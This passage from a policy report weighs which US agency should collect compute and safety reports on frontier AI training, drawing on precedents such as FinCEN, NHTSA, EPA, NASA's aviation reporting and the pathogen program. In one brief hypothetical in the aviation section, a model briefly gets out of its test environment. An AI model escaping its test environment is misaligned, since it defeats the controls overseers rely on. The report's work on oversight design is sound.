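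The second interest is revenue. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from selling certain chips to China. This was legally awkward because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control law forbids fees for license applications. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 chip there in return for 25%. The government found a better legal basis in January 2026, when it put a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips. Importers pay the tariff when the chips arrive from Taiwan for testing, which BIS requires before they go on to China.

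On $1 billion of chips, that tariff would bring in $250 million, more than BIS's budget for 2026. The money goes to the Treasury and does not pay BIS's staff, whereas MMS paid its staff partly from the money it collected. A secretary can still point to the total as an achievement, which makes it the kind of measurable goal that Biber describes. But this incentive mainly affects chip licensing, and it gives the department little reason to mishandle a report about a cluster in Texas.

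The government's stake in Intel creates a different problem. In August 2025 Intel agreed to sell the government about 10% of the company for $8.9 billion, with the money coming from grants the government had already awarded but not yet paid. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Intel doesn't train frontier models, but it competes with Nvidia and AMD for orders from companies that do. Nvidia also agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel that September. Compute reports could show how quickly each developer planned to expand and which chips it used. This information would be useful to anyone managing the Intel shares, and Intel's competitors would have good reason to ask who in the department had seen it.

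### Where a conflict would affect the reports

A duty to report restricts companies much less than a licensing requirement. The NRC can keep a finished reactor idle, and MMS could hold up a well, but receiving notice of a training run does not delay the run. Promotion therefore conflicts less with reporting than with licensing. Promotion and reporting can even help each other, since a department that knows how much computing power the country has can plan exports better. But the July text of the FRONTIER bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a dangerous model, so a report could lead to a restriction that hurts a company the department is promoting.

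Even without that power, officials would have discretion in several places, and outsiders would see little of it.

Favoritism is easiest to disguise in changes to the reporting threshold. Suppose a company in the export program planned a run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations and did not want to report it. An official could raise the threshold from 10^26 to 2 × 10^26 and describe the change as an update for better hardware, and the update might be reasonable. The July FRONTIER text allows only increases, so the official could not show impartiality by lowering the threshold at other times.

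Late filings are a harder test. If the developer with 120,000 chips filed its notice three weeks late while negotiating an export package with ITA, the penalty could reach $21 million at $1 million a day. That sum would be trivial for the company, but announcing the penalty would embarrass a partner of the department just before a foreign government signed a contract. An official could avoid this by granting an extension, and nobody outside would learn of it unless the law required a public record of extensions.

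An agency could also be selective about what it published. Individual reports would be secret, so the public would depend on summaries. A department that wanted to advertise American AI might publish the growth in computing power but leave out how many developers had reported poor red-team results. Critics already worry that CAISI's findings "could be altered or muted in deference to the tech industry", as ABC News put it. There is little evidence of this, since CAISI's reports stopped appearing and nobody outside can compare them with an edited version. For the same reason, outsiders would struggle to tell if an agency really was softening its findings.

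The department might also use the reports to help favored companies. An official choosing between two export packages could look up which developer was about to finish a larger model, and the other company could lose the contract because of information it had given the government. The official would probably see this as good preparation rather than misconduct.

### The other candidates

BIS does the least promotional work of the existing Commerce offices, and its long separation from ITA also favors it. CAISI is closer to the industry because its testing depends on agreements that companies can leave. Any new Commerce office would start without promotional duties but would report to the same secretary as the existing offices.

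Moving the reports to DOE would replace one conflict of interest with another, because DOE leads the Genesis Mission and needs AI companies to make it succeed. It would also be an odd lesson to draw from the AEC's history, since the 1974 law took reactor safety away from the part of the government that became DOE because that part also promoted the technology.

Among existing agencies, CISA has the least conflict between promotion and regulation. It has no program for selling AI and no share in a chip maker, and leaving a cluster unreported would not help it meet any other goal. Its reliance on voluntary cooperation is a milder problem than a secretary's interest in an export deal. A new independent agency would have no duty to promote AI, but if it took most of its first staff from Commerce or the AI companies, it might inherit their attitudes, as the NRC did from the Atomic Energy Commission.

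The conflict between promoting and regulating AI would remain at the top of the government whichever agency collected the reports. The president can direct the heads of all the candidate agencies and has made American leadership in AI a central aim. A separate agency would still help, because a president who wanted to protect a company would have to intervene with officials who had no reason of their own to protect it.

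### Remedies short of a new agency

The simplest protection is to keep promotional staff away from the reports. A statute could bar employees who work on AI exports, tariffs or the Intel shares from seeing a company's filing, but let BIS staff who track chip sales see it. It should also prevent the secretary from assigning promotional work to the reporting office. Separating staff has limits. MMS's accountants and engineers already worked in different states when the oil rig exploded, but that separation did not control what the agency's leaders valued. An access rule would at least stop the secretary's deal makers from using the data.

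Congress should put any separation in a statute. The AEC's split and the creation of BIS's under secretary were both statutory, and both survived many changes of administration. The split between offshore leasing and safety, which was not statutory, lasted less than fifteen years.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would require Senate confirmation for the head of its new office. This is a weaker remedy, because the official would still work for the secretary. BIS's head is also Senate-confirmed, but the Anthropic order in June 2026 was largely the work of officials above the bureau. Graham and Reilly's idea of a fixed term would add little now that the president can dismiss almost anyone who runs a regulatory agency.

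Outside audits seem more promising because they address the cause Biber identifies. An agency neglects a goal partly because nobody can measure it, and auditors can supply some of the missing measurements. Each year the GAO could count how many reports arrived late, how many extensions the agency granted and which companies got them. It could also check a sample of large chip deliveries against the filings and tell Congress how many clusters were missing, and having to publish that number would give the agency a reason to reduce it.

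The auditors would need a legal right to read the full reports, people who could understand them, and a deadline for the agency's response. The offshore safety bureau took until 2021 to finish some of the work that GAO recommended in 2016. After a delay that long, a frontier developer's reports would describe technology that nobody used any more. Commerce's inspector general could do quicker checks, but the president can dismiss inspectors general, and Trump removed more than a dozen in January 2025.

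Biber also describes a stronger arrangement, in which a second agency can block the first one's decisions. For example, the Fish and Wildlife Service decides whether other agencies' projects would endanger a protected species. Congress could similarly require another department's consent before Commerce raised the compute threshold or excused a missing report. A veto would be harder to ignore than an audit, but Biber warns that vetoes lead to delay and litigation. For a program with perhaps 60 reports a year, Congress could reasonably start with the audit and add a veto only over changes to the threshold, which would be rare and affect every company at once.

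## What do existing reporting regimes show about the choice of agency?

Annual audits would help Congress catch an agency that overlooked missing reports, but could not save a program whose own leaders wanted to end it. Since January 2025, the Trump administration has narrowed two federal reporting programs and proposed ending most of a third. A fourth, on international investment, has continued for about fifty years with little dispute. In these cases, the wording of the law seems to have mattered more than the choice of agency, though it also helped if the agency used the reports in its own work.

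### Company owners and the Treasury

In January 2021 Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act. It required most small companies to tell the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) who owned or controlled them, because criminals often hide money behind companies with secret owners. A company had to name anyone who held at least 25% of it or had substantial control over it, and provide each person's birth date and address and a copy of an identity document. FinCEN was a natural choice because banks already sent it reports of suspicious transactions and police already searched its databases.

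But FinCEN had little contact with the companies that now had to file, which it estimated at about 32.6 million. Filing opened in January 2024, and existing companies had a year to file. About a month before that deadline, roughly 10 million had filed. Many owners of the remaining companies had probably never heard of FinCEN. FinCEN had also only begun to give federal investigators access to the data, so few officials depended on it yet.

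Court challenges then disrupted enforcement, according to BDO's *FinCEN Final Rule Permanently Relieves U.S. Companies of Beneficial Ownership Reporting Obligations* (2026). In March 2025 the Treasury issued an interim rule that exempted every domestic company. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced on August 11, 2026, that the exemption was permanent. Only certain foreign companies that register to do business in the United States must still file, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026). These companies are probably well under 1% of those FinCEN originally expected to report.

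The Treasury could do this without Congress. The act lets the secretary exempt a class of companies if reports from them would not serve the public interest and would not be highly useful to security and law enforcement agencies. The Treasury cited this authority in its final rule, according to Thomson Reuters' *Domestic Entities Off the Hook for Beneficial Ownership Reporting Under Final Rule*. Its concern about the burden on millions of harmless small businesses was fair, but Congress probably did not intend the clause to exempt nearly everyone the law covered.

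The clause also requires the attorney general and the secretary of homeland security to agree in writing. This check is limited because both work for the same president as the Treasury secretary. Similarly, a second department's veto over changes to the compute threshold could stop a self-interested official in Commerce, but not a president who wanted the program to end.

Butler Snow's *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act* (2026) cautions that the exemption may not be the end of the act for domestic companies. Aschettino's *FinCEN Permanently Frees U.S. Companies and Persons From CTA Beneficial Ownership Reporting* reports that FinCEN plans a one-time deletion of the data on Americans, in coordination with the National Archives. A later secretary could withdraw the exemption but would then have to start collecting the data again. A compute law could guard against this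 loss by making developers keep copies of their own reports for several years. It could also set a fixed date for deleting the agency's files, so that officials couldn't choose when to erase them.

### Crash reports on automated vehicles

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Transportation Department, investigates vehicle defects and oversees recalls. Congress never told it to collect reports on crashes involving automated driving, but in June 2021 NHTSA used a general power to order "any person to file reports" and sent an order to about 100 named companies. BIS did much the same with its AI survey in January 2024. Naming the companies is quick and makes clear to each one that it must file, but it misses any company the agency doesn't know about.

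NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) gives companies five days to report a serious crash if an automated system was on during the crash or the 30 seconds before it. A crash counts as serious if, for example, it kills someone, sends someone to the hospital, hits a pedestrian or sets off an air bag. Companies whose systems can do all the driving, at least in some conditions, must also report lesser crashes monthly, generally when the damage exceeds $1,000. The maximum fine is $27,874 a day for each violation. At that rate, hiding the earlier example's training run for all 24 days would cost about $670,000, less than the FRONTIER Act's maximum for one day.

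NHTSA relies on these reports in its own investigations. In October 2024, four of them prompted it to investigate whether the driver-assistance system in about 2.4 million Teslas works properly in fog, dust or sun glare.

NHTSA has also acted against a company for filing a misleading report. In October 2023 a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's report left out the dragging, which was visible on the vehicle's video. Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million in September 2024, and that November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report. An AI developer's omission might be harder to expose, since few people outside the company would have a record of a red-team test.

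The crash data have a weakness that a compute rule could easily share. A company must report only the crashes it learns of, and some companies learn of far more than others. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that a manufacturer whose cars send it data automatically may report more crashes than one that depends on customers' complaints. Companies also don't have to report how many cars they have on the road or how far those cars drive, so nobody can compare their crash rates from the reports alone. Some companies even confused driver-assistance systems with fully automated ones. A developer always knows about its own training run, but a cloud operator that must report only what it knows about its customers has a reason not to ask, so the law should require it to find out.

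The Transportation Department kept this program, which had looked likely to end. Reuters reported in December 2024 that Trump's transition team wanted to drop it. Tesla had filed most of the reports and disliked the rule, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had spent more than $250 million helping to elect Trump. The department narrowed what companies had to report and did little about underreporting, according to Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program*. For example, companies no longer have to report a crash just because a car with only driver assistance, the kind of system in most Teslas, had to be towed.

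The program probably survived partly because ending it would have deprived NHTSA's investigators of their quickest source of information. Ending it would also have attracted attention, because the public could see the data. But its legal basis remains weak, because the current order lasts three years from April 2025 and the administration could let it lapse in 2028. NHTSA seems to want to continue the program. In May 2026 it sought three more years of White House approval for the reporting form, according to its *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*.

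### Greenhouse gas reports

In a budget law for fiscal year 2008, Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to write a rule requiring greenhouse gas reports from all sectors of the economy. The law set aside at least $3.5 million for the work, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *GHG Reporting Rule Proposal* (2025). EPA was the obvious choice because it already regulated most of the large polluters, and big power plants had been sending it carbon dioxide measurements since the 1990s. EPA finished the rule in October 2009, less than two years after the budget law.

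About 8,200 sites now report each year, according to the Federal Register (2026). They are mainly facilities that emit the equivalent of at least 25,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide, together with fuel suppliers and sites that store carbon dioxide underground. Most file on time, and EPA's software checks the figures for obvious errors. But companies calculate many of their emissions rather than measure them, and the calculations can be badly wrong. In 2018 a team led by Ramón Alvarez of the Environmental Defense Fund estimated that the oil and gas industry released about 60% more methane than EPA's national inventory showed. An AI developer could likewise file on time and still undercount its operations.

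The program survived Trump's first term, but in September 2025 EPA proposed to end reporting for 46 of the program's 47 industry categories. EPA argued in the Federal Register (2025) that no law required these reports and that for many industries it had never clearly intended to use them for regulation. *Comments of the Attorneys General* (2025), submitted by the attorneys general of 23 states, supported the proposal and argued that the program exceeded EPA's general power to collect information under the Clean Air Act.

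That argument has some merit, since the budget law told EPA to write the rule but did not itself require companies to keep reporting. But the Clean Air Act lets EPA collect information for carrying out almost any of its provisions, and EPA relied on that power for 15 years. EPA also used the reports for the national emissions inventory, and according to the Harvard analysis, ending them would hamper EPA's decisions and the work of states and companies.

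EPA treated the remaining category, oil and gas, differently. In 2022 Congress had created a charge on the industry's excess methane and based it on the reports, so EPA could not abolish them. It proposed to suspend them until 2034, because Congress had since postponed the charge until then. EPA followed the wording of the law closely even within the industry, proposing to permanently end reporting by companies that distribute gas to homes, which do not have to pay the charge.

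EPA received numerous comments from companies and trade groups asking it to keep at least part of its greenhouse gas reporting program, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting* (2026). In *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data*, Santarsiero (2026) wrote that the oil and gas industry tried to weaken the methane rules while saving the federal system it relied on. Companies that store carbon dioxide, for instance, use their EPA reports to support claims for a federal tax credit. AI developers might also value compute reports if filing one counted toward requirements set by states or federal customers.

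By December 2026, EPA had not made a final decision on the repeal. It had postponed the deadline for 2025 reports twice, from March 31 to October 30, 2026, and then to March 10, 2027. When it announced the first delay, EPA said it would have finished the repeal by October (Chemnick 2026, *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*). It said it needed the second delay partly to have more time to consider comments (EPA 2026). The reporting duty still legally exists, but companies will have gone more than 11 months past the original deadline without having to file. The developer in the earlier example could complete 14 consecutive training runs in that time.

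### Investment surveys

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the part of the Commerce Department that calculates gross domestic product, runs compulsory surveys of international investment under a 1976 law. American companies report on their foreign businesses, and foreign-owned companies report on their American ones. The surveys cover sales, employees, assets and payments between parent companies and their subsidiaries. Some are quarterly, and BEA conducts a much more detailed one every five years. A foreign investor that buys or starts a large enough American business must generally report it within 45 days.

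President Ford signed the law, and the surveys have continued under every president since. BEA needs the answers for its own statistics on trade and investment. It contacts many of the same companies year after year, so their accountants know what to expect. The law allows fines and prison for refusing to answer, but BEA relies mostly on reminders and phone calls.

Companies also have little to fear from answering honestly, because BEA may use the reports only for statistics and analysis, and no official may use them to tax, investigate or regulate the company that filed them. This arrangement would suit a law meant only to inform Congress how fast computing power was growing, but it would be a poor fit for a law meant to reveal dangerous or undeclared training runs, for the same reason that EIA's surveys would be.

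### Who already receives reports on frontier AI?

Legislators in Brussels, Sacramento and Albany have each sent frontier AI reports to a different kind of body.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up its AI Office in 2024 to oversee general-purpose models under the AI Act, a law on AI products sold in the EU. The office sits in the Commission department that also regulates large online platforms. It is the only one of the three bodies to which developers must send something close to a compute report. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of using more than 10^25 operations to train a model, or of learning that it will. The developer must also keep records of the operations, training time and energy used, and hand them over on request.

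The example cluster would reach 10^25 operations on the third day of its 24-day run. Even if the developer waited until then to start counting the two weeks, the notice would be due about a week before the run ended. The developer should normally file earlier, because it would know from its plans that the run would reach the threshold. BIS's proposed quarterly notice could have arrived two months after a run. But the European duty depends on offering the model in the EU, so it probably would not apply to a model that an American company used only internally in the United States.

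The AI Office had about 125 staff in 2025, roughly four times as many as CAISI in August 2026, though only some of the Office's staff work on frontier models. It also receives developers' safety documents and reports of serious incidents. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, but this power took effect only on August 2, 2026. Four months is too short to judge how firmly the Commission will act.

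California chose its Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the response to wildfires and earthquakes, to collect reports from AI developers. Since January 2026, developers have had to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). Large developers also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

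The emergency office is well suited to part of this job because it runs a warning center around the clock, already receives mandatory reports of chemical spills, and houses the state's cybersecurity center. It is much less clear that its staff can judge whether a developer has understood the risks of an unreleased model. It is also unclear how many people the office has assigned to AI. Only the state attorney general can seek penalties. The office's first yearly summary of incidents is due in January 2027.

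New York put the new office that will administer its RAISE Act in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and large ones must keep information on their ownership and business up to date with the state, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes. The office has no results yet, and its eventual size is uncertain.

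The New York Department of Financial Services regulates finance, but it already does much of the work that collecting AI reports would involve. Since 2017 it has required banks and insurers to report cyber incidents within 72 hours, and it charges the companies it supervises for the cost of its work. It also enforces its rules. In 2022 it fined Robinhood's cryptocurrency business $30 million, partly over weak cybersecurity. But it has no comparable experience of judging frontier models, so it will need to hire or borrow people who have it.

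Neither state will receive a list of training runs or clusters. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that both laws place duties only on developers. An earlier California bill would also have covered companies that provide computing power, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The states' experience will therefore show more about handling incident reports than about checking compute.

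### Was it the agency or the statute?

| Federal reports | Did Congress specifically require them? | Does the collecting agency use them? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company owners, FinCEN | Yes, but the secretary may grant exemptions | Partly; the main users were to be investigators elsewhere | Domestic companies exempt |
| Automated vehicle crashes, NHTSA | No | Yes, to find defects | Narrower, but still in force |
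| Greenhouse gases from most industries, EPA | Only through an instruction in a 2008 budget law | Yes, but seldom to regulate those industries, by EPA's account | Repeal proposed; reports postponed |
| Greenhouse gases from oil and gas, EPA | Yes, since 2022 | Yes, to calculate a methane charge | Suspension to 2034 proposed; reports postponed |
| International investment, BEA | Yes, since 1976 | Yes, for economic statistics | Continuing |

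The clearest comparison is within EPA, where the same officials, under the same president, proposed to abolish the reports that no current law required but only to suspend most of those that a law did require. The choice of agency cannot explain that difference. FinCEN's experience shows that a specific mandate does not protect reporting if the law also grants a broad power to make exceptions. CISA's chemical plant program failed because its statute had an expiry date.

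NHTSA's program is the best evidence that the choice of agency matters too. NHTSA had no specific mandate, yet its program held up better than FinCEN's, probably because its investigators needed the reports every week. FinCEN collected reports mostly for others to use and had barely begun to share them. If this explanation is right, Congress should give compute reports to an office that needs them for its own work. BIS could use them to track chips, and CAISI could use them to decide which models to test and when. An office that only stored the reports for other agencies would have less reason to defend the program.

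An agency's previous contact with filers seems to improve compliance more than it helps a reporting regime survive. EPA and BEA knew many of their companies before reporting began, while FinCEN had to find and educate millions of filers it had never dealt with. Previous contact should count for less in choosing an agency for AI reports, since one official could telephone 15 developers in a day. It matters more for the cloud operators, chip sellers and utilities whose records would help check the reports, and BIS and DOE have a head start with them.

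FinCEN's reports fit its mission closely, but that did not protect it either. Among the three bodies that receive AI reports, California's suits urgent warnings, New York's suits enforcement, and Europe's suits a law about products, so they don't show that one kind of agency is the obvious choice. Each will have to gain much of the technical knowledge it needs, whatever its original mission.

These lessons come from only four federal programs, and some deserve more confidence than others. All the recent cuts happened under one president, and climate policy divides the parties far more than AI reporting currently does. FinCEN's rule also affected tens of millions of small businesses, whose complaints carried weight that those of a few wealthy developers would be less likely to carry. None of the four programs belonged to an independent commission, so they cannot show whether a commission would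 have resisted the cuts longer. The evidence is good enough to help draft a law, but too limited to rank BIS, CAISI, DOE and CISA.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act grants no general power to exempt companies, but it lets the under secretary raise the compute threshold without limit. If an official raised it from 10^26 to 10^28 operations, the example cluster would need more than six years of continuous training to reach it. The law would then no longer cover almost any developer, even though Congress had not repealed it. Congress could prevent this by capping how far the agency may raise the threshold without a new vote. It could also write the first filing date into the statute, so that an agency could not keep postponing it as EPA has done.

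## Could the work be divided among several agencies?

No candidate is strong at every part of the job. BIS can trace chips and fine companies, CAISI has people who understand frontier models, and DOE has supercomputer engineers and weapons scientists with clearances. Congress could give each agency the part it does best. Staff can log filings and notice missing ones without knowing how models learn. Judging a red-team test requires a good deal of that knowledge but no power to impose fines, and only people with clearances can compare a model's answers with weapons secrets.

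Laws commonly divide work among agencies. The average law gives powers to almost three executive agencies, according to *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip*, a political science article. How well a division works depends largely on how information passes between the agencies.

### How the 2023 order divided AI work

Executive Order 14110 gave Commerce, DOE and DHS different tasks:

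- Commerce collected developers' reports through BIS and wrote testing guidance through NIST. It was to set the reporting thresholds after consulting the departments of State, Defense and Energy and the director of national intelligence.
- DOE had 270 days to plan tools for testing whether models could help with nuclear, biological or chemical threats, or with attacks on infrastructure.
- DHS had to study how people might misuse AI to make such weapons, collect other agencies' assessments of the risks to critical infrastructure, and set up an advisory board.

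A White House council coordinated the work. The Biden White House reported that agencies met every deadline in the first 270 days. The quality of their work was uneven, however. The agencies responsible for critical infrastructure had 90 days to send DHS their risk assessments, and in December 2024 the GAO reported that none of them had measured both how likely a harm was and how bad it would be. This was partly because DHS had given them all incomplete instructions. Compute reports could have a similar problem if BIS wrote the form without asking CAISI what information it needed.

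The order set no procedure for passing a company's report from Commerce to DOE or DHS, and BIS has not disclosed which agencies saw its survey responses. The order is therefore decent evidence that a president can quickly assign separate tasks to several agencies, but it provides little evidence about whether they can handle one report together.

Responsibility for AI is still divided in 2026, though less clearly. The national cyber director's office, Commerce, the Treasury and the Pentagon all have a part. Administration officials told Gold that the division suits a technology that affects many industries, but Gold found little agreement in the White House about who is ultimately responsible. For example, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk early in the year, but the company kept working closely with the White House while it fought the designation in court.

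In October, Senator Cantwell and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, proposed a more orderly division of the work. They asked the administration to have NIST and CAISI develop standards, and to give CAISI, DOE and DOE's laboratories the capacity to test models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach to AI*. Their letter was about testing rather than compute reports, but it suggests that members of both parties would accept a shared role for Commerce and DOE.

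### What Congress gains and loses by splitting authority

*Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) examines why Congress so often gives several agencies parts of the same problem. Congress may want different kinds of expertise, or it may want to make regulatory capture harder by forcing an industry to lobby more than one regulator. A second agency can also catch what the first one misses. If the offshore drilling regulator failed to enforce its safety rules, for example, a Coast Guard inspection might still find the fault. But many divisions arise because committees want a share for the agencies they oversee, or because laws accumulate over decades without anyone planning the result.

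The drawbacks of dividing the work include duplicated effort, delays and gaps that each agency assumes another is covering. It also becomes less clear which agency is responsible, and members of Congress can take credit for successes and blame agencies they do not oversee for failures. Once the work is divided, the agencies and committees that benefit will usually defend the arrangement.

For compute reports, expertise is a much stronger reason to divide the work than preventing capture. BIS and CAISI both answer to the commerce secretary, so dividing the work between them would not restrain a secretary who wanted to protect a company. Giving part of the work to DOE would be a better check, but a developer with access to the president would still need to lobby only the president.

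Freeman and Rossi favor better coordination over merging agencies. A law can invite one agency to consult another or require it to get the other's consent. Agencies can also divide up tasks by memorandum or write rules together. In 2010, for example, the EPA and NHTSA issued joint standards for car emissions and fuel economy so that manufacturers would not have to design cars around conflicting rules.

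They also consider presidential leadership crucial, but relying on it looks riskier in 2026, when the White House reportedly kept CAISI out of meetings with other agencies. Congress could instead require agencies by law to consult each other. Shah (2018), in *Congress's Agency Coordination*, warns that such laws may blur accountability and insulate agencies from the president. Some insulation might help a reporting program, but to keep accountability clear, the statute should make one agency responsible for each decision.

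### Aviation: NASA listens and the FAA enforces

On December 1, 1974, a TWA flight approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too soon. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain, but that airline had warned only its own pilots, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

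The FAA started a national reporting program in May 1975. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognized that pilots would hesitate to admit mistakes to the agency that could punish them, so it asked NASA to run the system as a neutral third party. NASA began taking reports in April 1976.

According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days and may call the sender with questions. NASA then removes everything that could identify the sender, returns the part of the form with their name to the sender as proof of filing, and destroys the original. If a report reveals a hazard, NASA alerts whoever can fix it.

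An FAA regulation bars the agency from using the reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation in another way, it will waive the penalty as long as the person reported the incident to NASA within 10 days, the violation was accidental, and the person had no other violation in the previous five years.

The system received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. By April 2026 it had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts. A 1994 review by the National Academy of Public Administration was favorable. But funding has been a weakness. Linda Connell, the program's former director, told InvestigateWest that it had been flat since 1997 while the number of reports rose sharply.

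NASA also has no power to correct the problems reported to it. It depends on the FAA, which does not always act on safety data. Before an Army helicopter and an airliner collided over the Potomac River in January 2025, killing 67 people, available data showed repeated close encounters near the airport. The FAA did not analyze the danger sufficiently or respond in time, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*. The FAA has many sources of data besides NASA, so this was not a failure of the reporting program. But it shows a risk in any design where the people who understand a danger have no power to address it.

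NASA's method of removing names would not work for the main compute reports, because readers could still tell which company owned a 120,000-chip cluster. It would suit voluntary reports of near misses, such as a model that briefly got out of its test environment. Developers could send these to CAISI, and the law could bar BIS from basing penalties on them, with the same exceptions for accidents and crimes as in aviation. The barrier would be weaker than the one between NASA and the FAA, though, because CAISI and BIS both answer to the Secretary of Commerce.

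### Pathogens: two departments run one program

The Federal Select Agent Program regulates laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens and toxins, such as anthrax bacteria and ricin. It began with a 1996 law that Congress passed after a man obtained plague bacteria by mail. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gave the work to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). After the anthrax attacks of 2001, Congress expanded the program and gave the Department of Agriculture (USDA) similar authority over threats to animals and plants. USDA assigned its part to its Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS). The CDC and APHIS share responsibility for pathogens that threaten both people and animals.

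At the end of 2024 the program had 230 registered organizations. CDC was the main contact for 193 of them and APHIS for 37, and the two agencies jointly managed 50 of the 230. They conducted 196 inspections that year, 53 of them jointly. The FBI checks everyone who wants access to the pathogens, and other offices investigate serious violations and can seek fines. The program therefore already divides vetting, inspection and punishment among different offices, and it has about four times as many registrants as a compute program would have reports.

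The arrangement has produced several of the problems Freeman and Rossi describe. GAO's *Overlap and Duplication* (2013) found that more than one federal agency had inspected about 15% of registered organizations within two years. Inspections by DHS and the Defense Department tended to repeat the work of CDC and APHIS. An average inspection cost a laboratory nearly $15,000 and took up 380 hours of staff time. The expense would be minor for a frontier developer, but similar questions from three agencies would take up the time of the few engineers who could answer them.

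Enforcement was inconsistent too. The program referred some laboratories for investigation after they failed to kill pathogens completely, but it did not refer two such incidents at HHS in 2014. It had no written criteria for referrals, according to GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016).

A later report with the same main title, GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017), examined the conflict of interest that arises because CDC and APHIS both own laboratories that the program inspects. In March 2015 they agreed that CDC would lead all inspections of USDA's laboratories, but APHIS led at least three of those inspections later that year. Its officials said they had overlooked the change. The agencies also had no joint strategic plan. Officials and many laboratories still saw benefits in the structure, partly because inspectors could consult CDC and APHIS scientists about unfamiliar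 techniques.

The agencies have since fixed much of this. They put the inspection rule into a joint procedure, began meeting every two weeks to plan inspections, and developed shared training. By 2020 they had taken steps on all 11 recommendations, and GAO now lists them all as implemented. From 2022 to 2024 the program met its 30-day target for every inspection report. In 2025 it met the target for 88%, and 19 of the 20 late reports followed a lapse in funding at both departments, according to the Federal Select Agent Program. Commerce and DOE are usually funded by separate spending bills, so one could shut down while the other stayed open.

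A shared program can therefore work, but this one took well over a decade to become stable. A single agency can also use several kinds of expertise. In Great Britain, one independent health and safety agency oversees laboratories that handle pathogens.

### A divided design for AI

Congress could have BIS receive compute reports and enforce the law, CAISI analyze the reports, and DOE's laboratories check technical claims. Developers would file once, with BIS. BIS and CAISI would write the definitions together, with advice from DOE, and a public memorandum would set deadlines for each agency.

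#### A late report

The developer's 24-day run starts on May 1. Its notice is due on April 15 but arrives on May 6. BIS can see from the date alone that the notice is late, so it should be able to start a penalty case without anyone's consent.

Dividing the work is more likely to harm the analysis. If BIS, CAISI and a DOE laboratory each took ten days, one after another, they would finish on June 5, eleven days after the run ended. If BIS forwarded the report on the day it arrived and all three worked at once, they would finish on May 16, with nine days of the run left.

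A missing report is harder to detect when several agencies share the work, because each may hold only part of the evidence. BIS might know about the chips, and DOE about the electricity. The law should make BIS responsible for finding those who fail to file and require the other agencies to give it any relevant information they may lawfully share.

#### A suspected false report

Suppose the developer reports only 5 × 10^25 operations, the low figure from the earlier example. CAISI's analysts ask a DOE laboratory to check the figure, and it calculates that the run would have used about 8 × 10^25 operations at the efficiency Oak Ridge reached on its Frontier supercomputer. The laboratory could reasonably doubt the reported figure but could not conclude that it was false. BIS would then have to demand the training logs and the cloud company's bills, and decide whether to seek a penalty.

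This case could easily stall at CAISI, which depends on developers' cooperation and might accept a weak explanation. A written rule would help, such as one requiring CAISI to refer to BIS any figure more than 25% below its own estimate. The developer's figure is about 37% below CAISI's estimate of 8 × 10^25, so CAISI would have to refer the case even if it believed the explanation.

DOE also has a conflict of interest, since its laboratories work with AI companies on the Genesis Mission. The pathogen program's solution would work fairly well here. A laboratory that had a project with the developer would have another laboratory without such a project do the check.

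#### A report that becomes classified

Suppose the red-team section includes a model answer containing a real fact about nuclear weapon design. By the time a DOE scientist recognizes it, BIS and CAISI have copies on unclassified computers. Security staff would have to find and remove every copy, and uncleared analysts at CAISI would lose access to the report halfway through their work.

Splitting the report before filing would prevent most of this. The developer would send nuclear test results directly to DOE through a secure channel and tell BIS only that it had done so. BIS would keep the dates, the number of operations and the cluster's location, which are all it needs for most penalty cases. DOE would give CAISI an unclassified summary where possible and show the full results to a few cleared people at BIS and CAISI. Without that access, nobody outside DOE would know about the danger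 or be able to tell if the department had failed to act.

### Naming a secretary instead of an office

A statute could assign these tasks to particular offices, or it could name the secretaries of commerce and energy and let them choose the offices. Congress named secretaries in the pathogen law, which made the program easier to adapt. In 2003, after auditors raised concerns about conflicts of interest, CDC moved its part of the program to an office with no registered laboratories, and it did not need a new law to do so.

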